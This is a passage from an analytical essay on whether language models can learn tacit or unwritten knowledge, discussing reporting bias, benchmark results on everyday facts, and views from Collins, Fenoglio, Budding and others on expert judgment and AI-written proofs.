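The weak point of the argument is the inference from steps 2 and 3 to step 4, because a reader of many texts might learn something that none of them states.

A language model can learn a rule of grammar that few people could state, because nearly every writer follows it. For example, English speakers say "a lovely little old house", and "an old little lovely house" sounds wrong to them, though few could explain the order. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes the evidence that language models learn grammatical rules as fairly robust. This challenges the view that models can't learn collective tacit knowledge, since language was one of Collins's main examples of it. Collins accepts that the models write brilliantly fluent English, and explains that nearly all the people whose text they learn from are fluent writers.

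Weak hints can add up in the same way for facts about the world. Writers of ordinary stories do not state that restaurants serve steaks without concrete, but many stories make slightly more sense if this is true. Suppose a reader initially puts the odds at 1,000 to 1 against some regularity, and each story is 10% more likely if the regularity holds than if it does not. After 100 independent stories, the odds in its favour have grown by a factor of 1.1^100, or about 13,800, to roughly 14 to 1, even though the regularity was never stated. Pretraining pushes a language model in the same direction, though without this calculation, because a model that captures the regularity predicts the stories better.

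The same arithmetic explains the failure with the cake. Text written elsewhere is equally likely whether this office empties or fills up on Fridays, so each text multiplies the odds by 1, and a million texts leave them unchanged. The empty Fridays are a regularity to the people who work there, but to a model that has never read anything about the office, they are as arbitrary as a birthday. If the model has learned how offices usually work, it will give an answer that suits most offices but is wrong for this one. A bigger network would not help, but it would help if the user told the model in one sentence that the office is empty on Fridays.

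If writers tend to mention what is unusual, their texts may be misleading, which is worse than having no evidence. Suppose writers mention only the exceptions to some regularity, so that each text is 5% less likely if the regularity holds than if it doesn't. After 100 such texts, a reader who ignored this habit would cut the odds in the regularity's favour to less than a hundredth of what they were, and more reading would make the mistake worse. A better reader would allow for the habits of writers. Researchers can test how well models do this with everyday facts.

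Wittgenstein rejected the idea that a teacher keeps back something essential for the pupil to guess. In his view, a teacher can give the pupil every explanation that the teacher could give himself. If that is right, nothing hidden stops a model from learning a practice from examples, though having fewer or different examples, and fewer corrections, than a person gets may stop it. Thornton thinks that Collins reads Wittgenstein differently, roughly as saying that examples never convey the whole of a practice and that tacit knowledge fills the gap between what we explain and what we mean.

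The argument therefore holds for unwritten local facts and perhaps for regularities that writers misrepresent, but not for unwritten knowledge in general. Two writers have proposed stronger versions that do not depend on step 4.

### Collins on learning what truth is

In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) asked ChatGPT who he was. It listed six books as his. One had a mistake in its title and the wrong date, one did not exist as far as he could tell, and two had altered titles of books by other people. He attributes these errors more to ChatGPT having no grasp of the difference between truth and falsehood than to its lacking particular facts, and he says it has no such grasp because it never had a childhood.

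Collins divides the way people learn from their society into three stages. In primary socialisation, small children learn to speak and acquire moral concepts at home. In secondary socialisation, they learn to write at school, and in the third stage they learn the skills of an occupation. Parents call a rattle a rattle every time they show it to a baby. Collins suggests that this constancy teaches the child that the world is stable and that some descriptions of it are right, though he acknowledges that this is speculation. If the parents called the same object a rattle one day and a dog the next, the child might never learn to name anything.

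A language model starts with written text, which places it well into the second stage. A family limits what a child hears, and scientists limit whom they listen to, but on the internet the model meets every kind of opinion, including conspiracy theories and deliberate lies. Collins does not think that consciousness would help. He thinks a conscious baby who could somehow read, but whose only contact with the world was the internet, would not form a stable picture of the world either. He sees post-training as a late substitute for upbringing, in which paid workers act as surrogate parents. To give a machine a real upbringing, people might have to raise it in a family, as researchers once tried to do with the chimpanzees Washoe and Nim Chimpsky.

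Some later work counts against this explanation. Conflicting opinions on the internet may cause some errors, but Kalai and colleagues proved that a pretrained model would invent birthdays even if it had read only true statements. An upbringing isn't enough to prevent guessing either, since students who understand what truth is will still guess in an exam if a wrong answer loses them no marks.

Models also contain some information about whether their answers are right. Terven and colleagues trained a selector to filter a model's answers, and it caught most of the wrong ones. It did less well on unfamiliar questions, so it is far from a general sense of truth. But the result suggests that a model can learn part of the difference between true and false without primary socialisation.

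An anonymous referee objected that a later version of ChatGPT did not repeat the mistakes about Collins's books. Collins replied that this could be due to chance, or that the company might have added a check against lists of published books, which would leave the model's tendency to fabricate other things unchanged. If the company had found a deeper solution, he would want to know how it worked. He admits that he is not up to date with the technology, but says critics should make claims about what machines will never do without some further ingredient, because everyone learns something when such a claim turns out to be wrong.

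By that standard, later results partly contradict Collins. Google's Gemini 4 models almost stopped guessing on AA-Omniscience without a human upbringing. He could answer that post-training is itself a kind of socialisation, which developers supply late and by hand. That answer would save his theory, but he would also be conceding that further training can do much of what socialisation does.

Collins's own comparison with chess also suggests that models might learn to avoid fabrication in a way that has little to do with how children learn honesty. Dreyfus argued that grandmasters take in the board as a whole, and wrongly predicted that no computer would beat one. Computers won by calculating further ahead, though Collins says Dreyfus still helped people see that computers did not play as humans do. Collins may likewise be wrong about what machines need, even if he is right about how people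 learn.

### Fenoglio on answers without commitments

The second version concerns what it is to assert something. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, uses the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that someone who asserts something takes on a commitment. If a pharmacist tells a customer that two medicines are safe together, the customer can ask for reasons. If the advice turns out to be wrong, the pharmacist has to withdraw it and may have to answer for the harm. A model that produces the same sentence takes on none of these obligations. Fenoglio describes conversation with a model as asymmetric because only people judge whether the output is correct, only people are accountable for it, and it counts for something only if people take it up.

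On this view, hallucination is a mismatch between the standards people apply to an assertion and an output that carries no commitment to meet them, rather than a malfunction inside the model. Fenoglio concludes that hallucinations "cannot be fully eliminated through improved training alone".

In his account, users need tacit knowledge to ask good questions and catch bad answers. He does not argue that models make mistakes because they lack what nobody has written down. His example is "vibe coding", in which people describe a program in ordinary language and let a model write it. Experienced developers get code they can maintain, while novices using the same model get code that looks right but fails under inspection.

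Fenoglio calls the three conditions structural rather than empirical and says that they hold however capable the model becomes. If so, we can't infer from them how often a model is wrong, because they hold equally for a model that errs on half of all questions and for one that errs on one in a million. They also hold for a pocket calculator, which makes no commitments and cannot answer for anything, yet gets its sums right. If a model's output always met people's standards, there would be no mismatch, even though the model would still have committed itself to nothing.

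The claim that training cannot eliminate hallucination therefore needs other support. Fenoglio offers only a citation of the diagonal argument by Xu and colleagues, which is compatible with a very low error rate and with a model that avoids errors by abstaining. Fenoglio could say that even a model that was never wrong would not be entitled to its claims. That may be true, but it concerns responsibility and doesn't help predict how many answers will be false.

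His account is more useful on what happens after a model makes an error. He expects more capable models to be more persuasive, which makes it easier to forget that somebody has to check them. Suppose a model gives 20 wrong answers per 100 and its wary users catch 80% of them, so four get through. If a better model gives only five wrong answers per 100, but its users trust it and catch just 20% of them, four still get through. Further training could therefore reduce the error rate on a benchmark without reducing the number of falsehoods people believe.

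### Can a network hold what nobody can state?

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that tacit knowledge is what neural networks are good at. Budding argues that language models can have it in a sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies in 1990. Davies's definition falls between explicit knowledge, such as a stored rule that a traditional program can look up, and merely behaving as if one followed a rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs may fit the rules "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat" equally well, so its behaviour on ordinary pictures does not show which one it uses, if either.

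For Davies, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it meets three conditions:

- Its inputs and outputs have meanings.
- A single internal mechanism handles all the cases that fall under the rule. For example, one mechanism leads to "Paris" from every question about where the Eiffel Tower is, however the user words it.
- Those inputs share some property that sends them all to that mechanism.

Davies thought neural networks would fail the third condition because they represent the same thing differently in different contexts. For example, the pattern of activity for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns do not have to be identical. Language models represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, and she thinks this similarity is enough for the model to process them in the same way.

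Budding's evidence for a single mechanism comes from an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early open model. They disrupted the model's activity until it gave the wrong answer, then restored one part at a time to see which parts brought the right answer back. They then edited the weights in one of those parts so that the model would put the Eiffel Tower in another city. The new location mostly carried over to other wordings, while unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. If GPT-J had memorised each sentence separately, the edit should have changed only one sentence. In Budding's example, a model whose Eiffel Tower has moved to Berlin describes walking past the Brandenburg Gate to reach it.

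Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to carry over or changed facts they should not have. Other researchers found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the method may not locate where the model stores a fact. Budding also notes that philosophers dispute whether states of this kind count as knowledge. The edited model illustrates the problem, since it holds a falsehood in the same way it held the truth.

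Her conclusion also concerns how a model stores knowledge, rather than whether it can learn knowledge that nobody writes down. "Tacit" describes how the model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower, which many texts state outright. The experiment shows that a network can use knowledge without containing a readable statement of it. Grammar is better evidence that a network can learn what no text states.

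Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, goes further and tries to prove that language models hold knowledge that rules cannot express. If human-readable rules could describe everything a model does, they would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that developers built in the 1980s by interviewing experts and turning their answers into if-then rules. But expert systems are much weaker than language models. Cheng concludes that no such rules exist, and that rules cannot express the abilities that make language models better.

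The proof has a gap, because the historical record shows only that the rules people wrote were inadequate, not that every possible set would be. A computer runs a language model by following exact arithmetical instructions, so in one sense a complete set of rules already exists, but it is far too long for anyone to take in. That fits the explanation Cheng wants to replace, that knowledge stays tacit because there is too much of it to write down.

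Cheng's own explanation is that the parts of a skill depend on one another continuously. His example is Cook Ding, who carves an ox in the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese classic. The best angle for the cook's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he pressed a moment ago and at what angle. If-then rules describe this badly. But equations can relate quantities that depend on one another, as Polanyi's formula for the bicycle does, so Cheng's explanation does not show that the skill can never be written down.

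Even so, the history Cheng describes is good evidence against step 4. Developers spent years asking experts for their rules, but the resulting programs were disappointing. Networks that learned from examples did far better, at least in language, without anyone stating the rules. A network may therefore be able to learn a skill from a record of experts using it, even if the experts cannot explain how they do it.

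How well a model can learn a skill depends largely on whether there is a record of the skill being practiced. A chess program can play millions of games against itself and learn from every recorded move. Text is a good record of skills that people exercise in writing, such as grammar or programming, but a poor one of physical skills such as carving. A model that reads about Cook Ding, the butcher in the *Zhuangzi*, learns the story but gets no practice with the knife. Scientific judgment falls somewhere in between, since physicists publish their results but often decide in conversation which of their colleagues' papers to take seriously.

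## Do models learn everyday facts that texts leave unsaid?

Everyday facts are a good test of whether a model can learn what writers leave out, because almost everyone knows them and researchers can count how often texts mention them. Small language models from around 2020 mostly repeated the distortions in their training text. Much larger models overcame many of these distortions, and by September 2026 the best score on one test of everyday reasoning was slightly above the human average. But models sometimes fail to use an everyday fact they have learned, and models trained on captioned pictures have gaps that more captions of the same kind did not fill.

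### Why texts misrepresent ordinary life

Reporting bias is the tendency of texts to mention the unusual and leave out the obvious. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, measured it with counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000 times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". Phrases such as "my eyes" were about 390 times as common as phrases such as "my spleen", although nearly everyone has both.

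They also compared the counts with accident statistics. In 2006 the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, which is more than 1,200 motorcycle crashes for every plane crash. Yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. An estimate of the ratio based only on mentions would be wrong by a factor of about 2,700.

Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for the bias. The first comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. We might ask for a blue pencil, but we rarely mention that a pencil is yellow, and nobody says "I paid for the book and then I owned it". The second is that people write about what interests them, so they write more about murder than about breathing.

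People's writing can still imply facts they leave unsaid. Someone who writes "Both my legs hurt" assumes that people have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break, and a tree without branches is worth mentioning only because most trees have them. A reader who understood why people mention things could therefore learn what is normal from the exceptions. Most programs of the time relied on counting statements, and Gordon and Van Durme warned that reporting bias might limit how much human knowledge a program could learn from text.

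### The colour of a banana

In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". Going by those two phrases alone, we would conclude that about 81% of bananas are green. Writers call a banana green to show that it is unripe, but they usually have no reason to call one yellow.

In *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested whether language models pick up this distortion. They asked online workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colours. They also counted phrases such as "green banana" in books, and had 14 small language models complete sentences such as "Most bananas are". The models' answers correlated more strongly with the phrase counts (about 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement) than with the human ratings (0.40 to 0.43).

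The match with human ratings was slightly worse for objects with one typical colour, such as carrots. We would expect reporting bias to be strongest for these objects, and the books named a colour in only 5.6% of mentions, compared with 20.3% for objects such as shirts, which can be any colour.

The researchers also tested CLIP, a model that learns from pictures and their captions. They trained a small network to predict colours from each model's internal representations of 311 objects, then tested it on other objects. The correlation between its predictions and human ratings was 0.64 for CLIP and 0.55 for the best text-only model. Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone inherently limits what a model can understand. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to shape, material and size. It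 also found that models trained with pictures did better and that making models larger did not help.

These results suggested that reporting bias would persist as models grew, but the models in both studies were small. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the colour test with GPT-3 and with Google's PaLM, which had up to 540 billion parameters. They showed each model five questions with answers, then asked it to complete a statement about the colour of most bananas, carrots and so on. These are the results for PaLM:

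| Parameters | Typical colour correct | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with phrase counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 43.8% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 62 billion | 58.2% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 540 billion | 64.9% | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The most frequent colour in the phrase counts was correct for only 36.3% of objects. For objects with one typical colour, it was correct 44% of the time, compared with more than 80% for the largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM. Liu and colleagues examined ten of PaLM's errors on these objects and found only one clear mistake, a claim that picnic baskets are red.

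This is good evidence that a model can learn an object's usual colour from text that more often mentions an unusual one. It is less clear how the models learned this. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may memorise longer passages that state the usual colour, or may have learned that the word "most" calls for a typical colour. The second explanation would still count as learning what is normal. A model that predicts text well should predict "green" in many sentences about bananas, because writers mention green ones, but "yellow" in sentences about most bananas.

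The form of the question also affected accuracy. Without the five examples, the largest PaLM model was right for only 42.6% of objects, so a poor score does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

### Impossible and unlikely events

How likely an event is may be harder to learn from text than what colour an object usually has. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) tested five base models on pairs of sentences in which two participants swapped roles. In some pairs, one event was impossible, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In others, one was only unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". A model passed if it gave the more plausible sentence a higher probability, so guessing would succeed half the time.

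| | Possible or impossible | Likely or unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 93–98% | 74–84% |
| People | 100% | 95% |

Reporting bias could explain the difference. Writers almost never describe a laptop buying something, but they do describe unlikely events, because those make good stories. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but even the largest, with 30 billion parameters, did worse than people.

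However, the probability a model gives a sentence is an imperfect measure of what the model knows, because it also depends on how common the words are. When Kauf and colleagues replaced the main words with near-synonyms, the models' scores changed far more than people's ratings did. A model might also give a high probability to a sentence about a boy tutoring his nanny because it would suit a novel. The researchers deliberately left out models with post-training, which might have done better if asked directly which event was more likely.

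People can have the same difficulty when they depend on what others say. Kauf and colleagues cite research showing that blind people's beliefs about animals' colours reflected the poor information about colour in sighted people's speech.

Together, the colour and event studies suggest that larger models partly correct for reporting bias, but that models learn from text what is possible more reliably than what is likely.

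### What captions leave out

Pictures might seem to solve the problem, because a photograph shows a banana's colour whether or not anyone mentions it. But models that handle both pictures and text usually learn from pictures with captions, and people leave things out of captions too. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied four kinds of information that caption writers tend to omit:

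- Position. People write "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat left of a dog", because the order seldom matters and "left" depends on the point of view.
- Number. "A group of cats" takes less effort to write than "six cats" and is usually enough.
- Absence. Nobody mentions that a picture of a cat and a dog contains no parrots.
- Time. A caption for a picture of a boy throwing a ball rarely adds that the ball will fall afterwards.

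The researchers searched LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned pictures from the web, for words such as "under" and "before". They checked samples by hand to exclude phrases such as "jeans under $25". They then tested OpenCLIP models, which learn from this collection by matching pictures to captions, and several models that write text about pictures. In most tests, a model had to choose the right caption for a picture.

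| | Share of LAION captions | Score from guessing | OpenCLIP, five sizes | Best of all models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1% | 25% | 26–31% | 98.5% |
| Number | 1.7% | 11% | 43–64% | 92.3% |
| Absence | 0.1% | 25% | 12–13% | 64.7% |
| Time | 0.2% | 50% | 52–59% | 97.0% |

People could answer essentially all the questions. For comparison with the shares in the table, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION's captions. OpenCLIP did best on number, the most common of the four kinds of information, and did worse than guessing on absence. It tended to ignore "not" and so to choose captions that negated what the picture showed.

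Kamath and colleagues studied the effect of scale by comparing 32 OpenCLIP models that differed in size and amount of training data. More computing power improved counting, but at that rate, matching people would take several orders of magnitude more. It helped very slightly with absence and not at all with position or time. Adding captions translated from other languages lowered a small model's scores on three of the four tests, which suggests that speakers of other languages leave out much the same things.

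Kamath and colleagues go too far in saying this proves that scale alone cannot overcome reporting bias. They acknowledge elsewhere that scaling laws are only a hypothesis and could fail at much larger scales. OpenCLIP's training method may also contribute to the problem. The model can usually match a caption to its picture from the main objects alone, so training does little to teach it what "left of" means, even when a caption includes the phrase. LLaVA-1.5, which writes text about pictures, scored 38% on position with 7 billion parameters and 62% with 13 billion, but its scores on the other tests barely changed.

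The best scores in the table come from commercial models released in 2024. Their developers do not publish the training data, so we cannot tell whether size, better captions or something else produced the higher scores.

### Asking people to write down the obvious

Kamath and colleagues also tested a remedy. They paid people to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions and counted how many captions contained each kind of information:

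| Instructions | Position | Number | Absence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| Include positions and counts, among other things | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| Include all four kinds | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

The first two sets of instructions came from the existing datasets COCO and PixMo, and the researchers wrote the third. People could easily describe absence and time when asked, so the information was not too hard to put into words.

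Asking for longer captions did not have the same effect. When the researchers kept the general instructions but raised the minimum length from 8 words to 50, people mentioned position and number about twice as often, but none of the 50 captions they wrote mentioned absence or time. More text of the same kind can therefore repeat the same omissions.

The researchers could not afford to build a full training set with their instructions, so they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, the same share as in the captions written to their instructions. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary examples. The gain is small and covers only one of the four skills, but it shows that the right data can help where adding ordinary data does little. It is uncertain how much such data would help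 if used throughout pretraining.

Having a model write the missing descriptions is cheaper but less reliable. Much of LLaVA-1.5's training text came from GPT-4, and Kamath and colleagues found many errors in it, such as "left of" for an object on the right.

### Knowing a fact and using it

Recent tests of text models have moved from questions about everyday facts to questions that depend on them. In one example that spread widely online, a user of the social network Mastodon who wanted to wash a car asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that all four recommended walking. None of the answers accounted for the fact, too obvious to mention in the question, that the car has to be at the car wash.

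The chatbots might have lacked this fact or failed to use it. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) supports the second explanation. It tested seven models on the same question with different distances, and on a similar question about going to a coffee shop. At 100 metres, six of the seven preferred walking to the car wash. Their preference for walking varied with distance in much the same way for both destinations, but was always weaker for the car wash. So the models did take the need for the car into account, but only as one more reason to drive, when it should have decided the answer. Hiding the distance moved every model towards driving. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias, because the stated distance distracts the model from the unstated need for the car.

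A model's answer can also depend on the instructions it receives with the question. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials with a prompt that structured its reasoning, but in at most 30% of trials when that prompt was placed inside a longer one of the kind used in commercial products. The model must already have had the fact, so more training text about car washes would probably have made little difference.

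Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, tested eight models on 100 questions with traps of this kind. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning answered 80.3% correctly, while GPT-4o, an older model, answered 39.7% correctly. The models averaged only 40% on questions with an unstated physical requirement, such as whether to walk or sail to a dock where your boat needs repairs. They averaged 95% on questions about exponential growth, perhaps because the training text contains many versions of the puzzle about lily pads that double every day. Extended reasoning raised overall accuracy by only about three percentage points and lowered it on some kinds of question.

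Like the researchers who studied the car wash question, Tang concludes that models have the necessary knowledge but do not always activate it. But Tang chose the questions because they could mislead models, and did not formally test people on them. Every model got the same three questions wrong every time, and without human results we cannot tell whether those questions are easy for people or unclear.

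SimpleBench, another test with trick questions, does have a small human baseline. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, its makers gave some of the questions to nine people, who averaged 83.7%, while OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, scored 41.7%. Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4% by November 2025, according to SimpleBench, and Claude Fable later reached 81.9%. By September 2026, Tabbit had reported 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. With only nine people in the comparison, a three-point lead means little, but the gap of more than 40 points has clearly closed.

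A high score on one test of common sense does not guarantee a high score on another. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, gave 23 open models four well-known common-sense tests and eight tasks that depend on unstated knowledge. After allowing for the models' size and general ability, the common-sense scores consistently helped predict results on tasks about false beliefs and about whether a sequence of physical events makes sense, but they were poor predictors of how well a model recognised sarcasm. Some tasks had fewer than a hundred questions, and the models were older and smaller than today's best, so the exact pattern may not hold for newer ones. Still, developers who want to know whether a model understands what people leave unsaid in conversation should test that directly.

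### Which unsaid facts need other data?

Text alone seems to be enough for models to learn facts that affect many other things people write, such as that a car must be at the car wash to be washed, what colours familiar objects usually are, and that laptops do not buy things. Large models have learned many such facts without pictures. When they still get such facts wrong, developers probably need to train them to use what they know, for example by rewarding right answers to questions with unstated requirements.

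How often events happen is harder to learn from text, because writers choose interesting events. Some texts correct for this. A table of accident statistics gives the true ratio of motorcycle crashes to plane crashes, and a model that has learned to rely on such tables can disregard the number of news stories about each. But nobody publishes statistics on how often boys tutor their nannies. For ordinary actions such as blinking, Gordon and Van Durme suggested that programs could learn from video samples.

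Data other than text are most clearly needed for details that little else in the text depends on. For example, a caption that mentions a cat and a dog may not include which animal is on the left. The picture shows this, but a model that learns by matching pictures to captions may ignore it unless some captions mention it, so developers have to ask people to describe it or find another way to train the model on it. Pictures also leave out information that text provides. A photograph of a green banana does not show that green means unripe, but writers explain this because it is useful to people deciding whether to eat one.

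## Can models acquire the unwritten judgment of experts?

Nearly everyone knows that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, but only a specialist can tell at a glance that a new physics paper is not worth reading. Experts routinely make such judgments but rarely write down how they make them. A model without this skill might read a crank's paper correctly and still confidently state a falsehood, because it reports the paper's claim as established physics.

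Models have learned some expert judgment from records of what experts do and which work they cite. They do best when someone can check the result. They are still poor at judging whether research is good enough.

### Why physicists ignored a competent-looking paper

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that models lack the judgment scientists use at the frontier of a field, because scientists acquire it mostly by talking to one another. Their main example is Collins's 2014 study of physicists who detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, by sending laser light down long vacuum tubes. Collins sent a small group of these physicists a paper by a physics professor who argued that such detectors could not detect the waves.

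One of the physicists praised its text, equations and figures. They still recognised it as fringe science and decided not to follow it up, for these reasons:

- They had never heard of the author or the journal, or seen similar work by the author.
- The author had achieved little in science.
- The journal and the paper relied on a small circle of authors who cited one another.
- It looked like a typical crank's attack on relativity, and physicists had long since lost interest in those.
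- Its style seemed wrong in ways that are hard to put into words.

Collins himself added that physicists learn during their training which journals to read and which assumptions to accept, such as the need to remove the air, so they rarely give papers like this one any attention.

Collins and Thorne regard nearly all these judgments as tacit, and point out that language models take no part in the conversations in which physicists learn them. Their argument is based on what models have access to. They did not give the fringe paper to any model, so we do not know how one would have judged it.

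A model might have done quite well, because several of the reasons show up in written sources. It could use a search tool to look up the author's other work and check whether mainstream physicists cite the journal. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might learn similar criteria from text alone. But they object that nobody can say how much self-citation is too much, and joke that their own paper cites Collins a lot. They also think physicists would not trust a statistical measure of relevance, because it would reject every radical new idea.

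That objection applies to the physicists too. They rejected the paper partly because they did not know its author, and one of them acknowledged the risk of missing an unknown Einstein. It may be harder for a model to copy their judgment about when to make an exception. When Joe Weber, a respected physicist, claimed that his type of detector was far more sensitive than anyone had believed, his colleagues considered the idea. Researchers could test this by giving models a mixture of fringe papers, ordinary papers and unlikely ideas that physicists took seriously, and comparing the models' verdicts with the physicists'.

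### How unwritten knowledge gets written down

Some expert knowledge is unwritten at first but gets written down later. In the 1970s, scientists trying to copy a new kind of laser had circuit diagrams that showed a wire from a capacitor, which stores electric charge, to the laser's top electrode. The capacitor was heavy and about the size of a car battery, so the natural place for it was the bench, but a laser built that way did not work.

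Scientists who had spent time with a successful group tended to copy its layout, in which the capacitor hung upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode. This kept the wire between them short, which gave it low inductance, meaning that it did little to oppose a sudden change in current. People worked out this explanation and wrote it down only later.

A model trained on the early papers could have given confident instructions for a laser that would fail, while a model trained on the later ones could have given correct instructions. Collins and Thorne think many apparent gains in intelligence happen because people work something out in conversation and write about it, and then models learn it from the text or developers add it by hand. They accept that better designs and training methods also improve models, but argue that sudden success on a particular kind of question mostly reflects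 a change in what people have written. Models would always be behind, since people keep discovering new things.

They support this with the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle named after a game-show host. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to reveal a goat. The contestant should switch to door B, because A still has a one-in-three chance of hiding the car, which leaves B with two in three.

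In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a variant of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. It still recommended switching, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions of ChatGPT answered correctly, and Collins and Thorne presume that these versions had learned from online discussion of Fraser's puzzle or that developers had intervened. However, ChatGPT also correctly answered a variant that Collins made up, in which the doors were opaque but the goats defecated on their way in. Collins and Thorne say they do not know how it did this, but it had at least applied what it had learned to a new case, which their theory does not explain well.

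Collins and Thorne then wrote another version of the puzzle, in which the survivors of an apocalypse play the game. In the last week of April 2025 they gave it to 20 chatbots and model versions, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. All 20 advised the contestant to switch doors and try to win the car. Fourteen people also replied after reading an explanation of the original puzzle. Collins and Thorne set aside four of these replies, two because they gave no reasons and two because they disputed the original solution. The other ten all considered that a goat might be worth more than a car after an apocalypse.

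The contrast is striking, but the test was small and the question ambiguous. The survivors had agreed to play the Monty Hall game, in which the car is the prize, so a player might reasonably try to win it. The people were also not better at every part of the puzzle, since two of the ten wrongly thought the odds were now 50:50.

The result is also only weak evidence that models fail because nobody has written about the subject, since many stories describe survivors who need food more than cars. Collins and Thorne suggest another explanation, which they call overshadowing, in which a model gives the standard answer to an altered puzzle because people have written so much about the standard version. For example, GPT-4o gave a 50% chance of survival to a cat that was already dead when it went into Schrödinger's box. If overshadowing was the cause, the models had the knowledge they needed but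 did not use it, as with the car wash.

The journal *Synthese* published the paper in April 2026, a year after the tests, and much stronger models have come out since. Collins and Thorne predicted that models would solve the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two of publication, because people would discuss it. The puzzle is therefore now a poor test of their theory, because a model could pass either by reasoning better or by having read the answer. Testing each new model on unpublished puzzles would distinguish between these explanations.

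### Proofs that nobody had written

Collins and Thorne also wrote that models had reached PhD level at searching the literature but not at original thought. That remark is now out of date. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another later the same day. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that computer scientists had seen this problem since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in their field.

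The problem concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger grids, both have an enormous number of terms. There is a fast way to compute the determinant, but nobody had found one for the permanent. Anthropic's proof establishes that for an n × n grid, any method that uses only additions and multiplications needs at least about

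2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

steps, where c is some positive constant. A polynomial number of steps, such as n^k, can be written as 2^(k log n). However large k is, (log n)^(4/3) eventually grows far beyond any multiple of log n, so no polynomial number of steps is enough. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, calls this the year's most important result in the field so far.

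Both proofs come with a version that the program Lean can check line by line. The models could not have found the proofs in the literature, because nobody had written either one before. The models used known methods, including diagonalisation, as human mathematicians also do.

Collins and Thorne could reply that mathematics is a special case. They expect computers to contribute to what they call hypernormal science, such as molecular biology, where researchers agree so completely on their methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Mathematicians do agree on what counts as a proof, but that agreement had not made this problem routine, since they had failed to solve it for more than 40 years.

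Finding a long proof takes judgment, such as knowing which approach to try and when to abandon it. The proof checker never assesses that judgment directly, but training can still improve it, because better choices more often lead to a proof that passes. A model can therefore learn unwritten judgment if it affects a result someone can check.

Training of this kind does little to teach standards that the check doesn't cover. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Lean certified the proof. It can confirm that a theorem follows, but not that a citation is relevant or that a reader will understand the argument. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages from Dana Moshkovitz, an expert who had worked on the conjecture for many years. She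 found the paper impossible to read without help from AI, and thought its citations were often irrelevant and confusing.

People can supply the expert judgment that a model lacks. Three computer scientists used GPT-6.2 Astra to find a faster way to compute the network with the lowest total weight that connects a set of points. Aaronson reports that they credit AI with the main ideas but checked the work themselves, then simplified and clarified it.

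Models can also fall short when they have a clear measure of success. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent an AI training method that would match one developed by human researchers in a recent paper the models had not seen. The models could run experiments to measure their progress, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement.

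### Research without an answer key

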